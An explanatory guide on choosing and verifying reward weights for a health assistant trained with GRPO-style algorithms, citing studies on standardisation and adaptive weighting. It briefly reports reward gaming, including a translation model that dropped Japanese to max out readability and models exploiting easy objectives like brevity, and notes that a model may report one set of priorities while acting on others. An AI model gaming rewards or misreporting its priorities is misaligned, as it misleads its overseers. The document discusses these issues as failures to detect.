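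Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, explain that multiplying the evidence in this way fails when the assumptions behind one source are wrong. They propose keeping a broad range of possible trade-offs instead. In their example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The options run from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. A sensible assistant treats all the flights as possible favourites and asks her. The evaluator could likewise treat every brevity weight from 0.10 to 0.33 as possible and ask the panel about answers whose ranking changes within that range. A prior is most useful when the data are sound but limited, for example when correlated components leave a weight poorly measured, and is a bad remedy for hurried raters.

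If the scorer is at fault, repairing the component is the right change. *CoLD* (2025) does this for reward models that grade mathematical reasoning, by estimating how much of a score comes from length alone and subtracting it. This kind of repair can remove too much or too little. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length. They estimated that the improvement on length was smaller than simple comparisons suggested, and that the model may have started to penalise complexity. After a repair, developers should check the scorer against stakeholders' ratings again and refit every weight.

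For the health assistant, the best plan is probably to reset all three weights now, add the safety minimum, and collect unhurried comparisons for the next version.

### What to record

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to recalculate the weights from the record and see where judgment came in. For brevity, the record might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Materials | Versions of the training comparisons, scorers and questionnaires, and the brevity range of 3 to 8 |
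| Weights before the change | Learned 0.33 and panel 0.10, with intervals and the results of each elicitation method |
| Tests | Every test in the order run, with its sample size, the result that would have counted against each cause, and the actual result |
| Decision | Reset all three weights because the time limit explained most of the excess on brevity |
| Authority | Who decided, on whose behalf, and who disagreed and why |
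| Rejected remedies | A prior, because more hurried ratings would overwhelm the panel's view; a length limit, because the panel showed no threshold |
| Reasons to reopen | New raters, a new scorer, or patients complaining about long answers |

The developers should record the planned tests, with a date, before running them, and keep the results of tests that found nothing. An auditor can't otherwise tell whether they stopped at the first convenient explanation. The record should also identify the stakeholders whose choices guided the change, so that nobody reuses those choices to check the new weights. If the panel revised its weights, the record should include the original weights and each person's reasons, with a code instead of a name where the reasons mention someone's health.

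## Checking that training preserves the agreed weights

Converted to weights per point, the panel's priorities are about 0.70 for accuracy, 0.21 for safety and 0.08 for brevity. Putting those numbers in the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained health assistant will follow them. The assistant learns only from differences among the answers it generates, and many training algorithms rescale the scores or change the weights.

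### The trade-off and the learning signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models, generates several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's total reward. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's total and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

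The weights fix how many points of safety are worth a point of accuracy. How much each component influences training also depends on how much its scores vary within the group. Suppose the assistant's answers to one question have these standard deviations:

| Component | Weight per point | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 27% |
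| Safety | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Brevity | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | 20% |

The shares don't account for correlations between components. *MO-GRPO* proves that when components are uncorrelated and the group is very large, a component's correlation with the advantage equals its weighted standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Here the correlations with the advantage are 0.42 for accuracy, 0.85 for safety and 0.32 for brevity, in the same proportions as the shares.

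Accuracy has by far the largest weight but supplies only about a quarter of the training signal, because the answers hardly differ in accuracy. Most of what the assistant can learn from them therefore concerns safety. The reward is not at fault, since one point of accuracy is still worth 3.3 points of safety and GRPO still ranks the answers as the panel's weights would.

When every answer to a question scores the same on a component, that component provides no training signal, because each score equals the average. This is harmless if every answer scores 10, but if every answer to a question about chest pain scores 2 for safety, the assistant learns nothing about safety from that question, however large the weight. Developers can catch this by logging each component's average and spread during training, separately for each type of question.

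Some components are also easier to improve than others. *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often maximises it regardless of the assigned weights. Brevity is a likely candidate, since a model can shorten its answers without gaining any medical knowledge. The paper proposes giving the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, and reports that the model's behaviour then reflects changes in the weights more faithfully.

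This remedy changes the trade-off near the threshold. If the assistant earned brevity points only when accuracy reached 8, an answer scoring 8 for brevity would lose 0.64 points of reward if its accuracy fell from 8 to 7.9. Under the panel's weights alone, accuracy would have to fall by nine-tenths of a point to lose that much reward, so the panel should approve the threshold too.

### When standardising changes the trade-off

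Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation keeps the order of the answers to each question but changes how much each question counts. In an example from *GDPO*, two answers with rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two answers with rewards of 0 and 2. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, shows that this amounts to weighting each question's group of answers by one over its standard deviation, and warns that it can distort training when the size of a reward expresses a priority. For the health assistant, a question where a bad answer could kill someone might count no more than one about chapped lips.

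Dividing each component by its own standard deviation goes further and changes the trade-off between components. Suppose one answer is 0.3 points more accurate than another but 4 points less safe. Under the panel's weights, the more accurate answer gains 0.21 for accuracy and loses 0.84 for safety, so the safer answer scores higher. After standardising with the deviations in the table, the accuracy gain is one standard deviation and the safety loss is two. The less safe answer now gains 0.70 and loses 0.42, so training favours it. One point of accuracy is now worth 22 points of safety. If the algorithm calculates the deviations separately for each question, as *GDPO* does, this trade-off also varies from question to question.

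Standardising makes sense when nobody chose the scales deliberately. *MO-GRPO* trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, so they dominated under GRPO. In one example, a Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by no longer writing in Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, an AI judge preferred the GRPO-trained Llama model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With each score standardised separately, the figure was 68.8%.

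The health assistant's developers have already asked people what a point is worth, so they would be discarding that information. If they need components of similar size, they can divide the components by their fixed reference ranges of 3, 8 and 5, then multiply by the panel's swing weights of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. This gives the same trade-off on every question.

### Algorithms that move the weights

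Other algorithms change the weights on purpose, including one of two methods that Lu and colleagues published in September 2025. The second method is for developers who already have human preferences, and it keeps their weights fixed. It multiplies the whole reward by a single number, so the trade-off between components stays the same. That number is between 0.5 and 2, and is higher when the latest version of the model has found a better combination of objectives.

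Their other method doesn't assume any human preferences. It shifts weight towards objectives with more room to improve, and in the mathematics experiment it moved weight from conciseness to accuracy. With GRPO, the resulting models averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650-token answers, while models with fixed weights averaged 83.0–83.6% with 831–861 tokens. The answers were shorter even though the weight on conciseness had fallen, so a weight by itself is a poor guide to what a model will do.

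Lu and colleagues found limited gains for two other models, whose shorter answers were less accurate. This matters for the health assistant because stakeholders' weights are most important when the objectives conflict.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adjust for saturation, meaning how close the model already is to full marks on a criterion. They estimate saturation P, from 0 to 1, by averaging the scores of the sampled answers and giving the highest-reward answers more influence. Then they set

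new weight ∝ starting weight × (1 − P)²

and rescale the weights to keep their total the same. Across three models and six benchmarks, at least one of the method's two versions beat the strongest fixed method in all 18 comparisons, and the best average gains were 1.38 to 2.50 points. The improvement depended on continuing to adapt. When Huang and colleagues froze the weights after the first adjustment, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with fixed equal weights.

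In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) proposed weighting each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean. They argue that once a model has mastered a component, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise. Standardising amplifies this noise. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 on a mastered component become 1.41 after standardising, nearly as large as the 1.73 for a component the model is still learning.

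The gains were modest. On a test of tool use, the method raised a small model's accuracy under GRPO from 32.55% to 33.53%, and a larger model's from 36.27% to 36.35%. On summaries scored out of 20, it raised the average from 18.20 to 18.80. It added less than 3% to training time, while Lu et al.'s second method added 159–189%. He et al. tested only two rewards at a time. They also acknowledge that adding a constant to a component's scores changes its weight, so scoring accuracy from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 would reduce its weight.

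To see what these rules could do to the panel's weights, suppose the sampled answers average 8.5 for accuracy, 6 for safety and 5 for brevity, with the same standard deviations as before. The table uses the simple averages to estimate saturation:

| Rule | Accuracy | Safety | Brevity | Brevity points worth one accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's weights, fixed | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 8.3 |
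| Each component standardised | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 56 |
| Focal Reward | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| SAW, multiplied by the panel's weights | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Under both adaptive rules, a point of brevity is temporarily worth more than a point of accuracy. With those weights, the briefer response Y from the earlier sections would again score higher than the more accurate response X, which is the mistake that resetting the weights was meant to correct.

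### What an approved weight then means

These researchers adapt the weights during training because fixed weights keep rewarding criteria the model already satisfies and neglect those with room to improve. None of them claims that anyone's priorities change during training. But temporarily giving one criterion more weight can harm another when the two compete. For example, rewarding brevity can teach the assistant to leave out facts.

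Huang and colleagues started one set of runs with equal weights and another with weights suggested by GPT-4o. After the adjustment, the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Huang and colleagues present this as robustness, since developers don't have to worry much about the starting weights. But it is a drawback when developers have agreed those weights with doctors and patients, because the adjustment may not preserve them.

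However, a cosine similarity of 0.9 does not mean the weights are very close. The panel's range-adjusted weights (0.50, 0.40 and 0.10) and the original learned weights (0.33, 0.35 and 0.33) have a cosine similarity of 0.89, yet they differ on brevity by a factor of more than three. The 0.9 figure also comes from one model and compares average weights for groups of criteria with similar room to improve. The starting weight remains in the formula, so if two criteria are equally saturated, the one with twice the starting weight still counts twice as much.

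If the weights move during training, developers can save versions of the model throughout, score each version's answers with the approved weights, and keep the best one. It would also be sensible to finish training with those weights fixed. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) has a setting that turns off its adjustment for saturation and leaves only the prescribed weights, but it still standardises each component, so those weights apply to standard deviations rather than points.

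Some weights were never based on anyone's priorities. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use tools, with weights of 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.3 for choosing the same tools as a larger model, and 0.1 for making only valid tool calls. They monitored the reward components during training and changed the weights when one component dominated the others or when training became unstable, for example because invalid calls suddenly increased.

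Removing the component for valid calls, weighted at 0.1, lowered the score on a test of looking up information from 21.08 to 18.62, while tripling its weight brought no improvement. A small weight was enough, so the 0.1 doesn't mean that valid calls matter a seventh as much as correct answers. Raising the weight on correctness to 1.0 didn't help either, and mathematics scores slipped from 27.95 to 27.69. Choi and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences that small may be chance.

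The health assistant's developers might also find that the panel's weights make training unstable. They could reasonably change the weights, as long as they record the change as a training aid and test the finished model against the weights the panel approved.

### Building the weights in or applying them afterwards

Another option is to keep the weights out of training and use them to choose among the model's outputs. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that building one weighting into a model reduces flexibility.

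The argument is simplest for a model that estimates a probability. Suppose a doctor thinks a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If a health assistant accurately estimates the probability that a message is urgent, it should flag every message with a probability above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the doctor later decides on 20 times, the threshold drops to about 5% and the model doesn't need retraining. Training with the 10-to-1 preference built in might leave the model unable to tell a 5% risk from a 9% risk, because learning the difference would have improved its training score very little. Gans notes that this isn't inevitable. It happens only when the preference reduces the benefit of learning finer distinctions, and some common ways of weighting errors don't reduce it.

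For models that write text, Gans starts from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

probability after training ∝ probability before × exp(reward / λ)

A small λ means a weak penalty, so training changes the model more. Suppose responses X and Y are equally likely at first, and developers train on the clinicians' weights, under which X scores 0.785 and Y scores 0.425. With λ = 1, the trained model gives X 59% of the time when choosing between the two. With λ = 0.1, it gives X 97% of the time. Patients value X at 0.530 and Y at 0.650, so a patient would nearly always get the answer worth 0.12 less to her. A system that could still produce both answers could give each person the one they value more, if it had information about who was asking.

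Gans proves that choosing afterwards does better whenever training is aggressive enough, the weights can vary between uses, and different weights favour different answers. But he compares the trained model with an ideal selector, which learns the right weights before choosing and always finds the best answer the original model could produce. Such a selector can never do worse than a fixed model, so the theorem is almost true by construction. A practical selector may fall short of this ideal. If the original model writes an answer like Y once in 10,000 attempts, sampling eight answers will almost never find it.

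Gans accepts that building the weights in can be better when the objective is stable, when generating several answers takes too long, or when people don't make good use of the extra information. For the last case, he cites a study in which many radiologists overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments.

The health assistant's developers could reasonably build the safety minimum into training, then apply each group's weights to a handful of sampled answers. They would need to check that training hadn't made those answers nearly identical.

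### Testing the finished model

The developers need a comparison version of the assistant, trained the same way but with the original weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Without it, they can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the new weights or from more training. Training each version two or three times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Matched prompts show whether the assistant makes the right trade-offs. Suppose a patient asks for a quick answer about whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. In one version, she takes no other medicines and a single sentence is enough. In the other, she takes two blood pressure drugs that make ibuprofen risky for her kidneys, so a complete answer has to explain the risk and suggest an alternative. The panel's weights favour the complete answer in the second case, whereas the original weights could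 favour a shorter, incomplete one.

Clinicians should list the essential facts for each prompt in advance and count how many the assistant leaves out, which avoids relying on the scorers used to train it. A strict 40-word limit on some prompts would force the assistant to choose between giving the full facts and the warning, which tests how it balances accuracy and safety.

Developers can also estimate the weights again from the model's outputs. In the formula above, taking logarithms and comparing two answers to the same question gives

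change in log-odds of A over B = (reward of A − reward of B) / λ

Response X is 2 points more accurate than Y and 4 points less brief, so it gets about 1.07 more reward under the panel's weights. With λ = 1, training should nearly triple the odds of X over Y. Under the original weights, X would get 0.2 less reward than Y, and its odds should fall by about a fifth. A linear regression of the change in log-odds on the differences in component scores, over many such pairs, recovers the weights that training applied, up to a common scale. If the brevity weight is near 0.30 instead of 0.08, something in training has undone the correction.

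The formula assumes that training reached the best possible policy under the penalty, which real training rarely does. Standardising or changing the weights also makes the formula invalid. The estimates are therefore rough, but they should be accurate enough to detect an error that large.

A simpler method is to have the model choose between options and fit a logistic model to its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning them to choose between options such as condos according to randomly generated weights. The weights estimated from the models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. Training had therefore instilled the weights well but not perfectly, though estimation error may explain some of the gap. This test has another weakness for the health assistant, because a model that picks the right answer from two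 won't necessarily write it.

Asking the model for its weights is even easier. In the same experiment, the weights the models reported correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For base models without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about what people like. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains. The paper cautions that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing how they decide.

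*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar setup and defines faithfulness as the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights behind its choices, whether or not either matches the training target. An assistant could be perfectly faithful and still have the wrong priorities, or it could report the panel's weights exactly while acting on others. The reported weights are worth recording because they can suggest what to investigate further, but they can't replace a test of behaviour.

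For the last test, the developers should ask the stakeholders whose choices they set aside at the start to compare the old-weight and new-weight versions' answers to new questions, without telling them which version gave which answer. If the new version scores no higher under the panel's weights, training has failed to optimize the reward. If it does score higher but stakeholders don't prefer it, the problem is more likely to be the scorers or the weights. The developers should keep clinicians' and patients' choices separate, because patients gave brevity a weight of 0.40 when asked on their own, and some may well prefer the old version even if training worked.

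Several later changes should lead the developers to test again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model, training algorithm or way of standardising | Every test |
| New version of a scorer | Direct ratings of that component, then the matched prompts |
| A component's scores stop varying during training | Matched prompts that put that component at stake |
| New groups of users or kinds of question | Fresh judgments, and elicitation if priorities may differ |
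| A harmful answer or a run of similar complaints | New matched prompts based on those cases |

The matched prompts are quick enough to run before every release. The developers should set the acceptable number of omissions in advance and replace some of the prompts each time, in case old ones end up in the training data.
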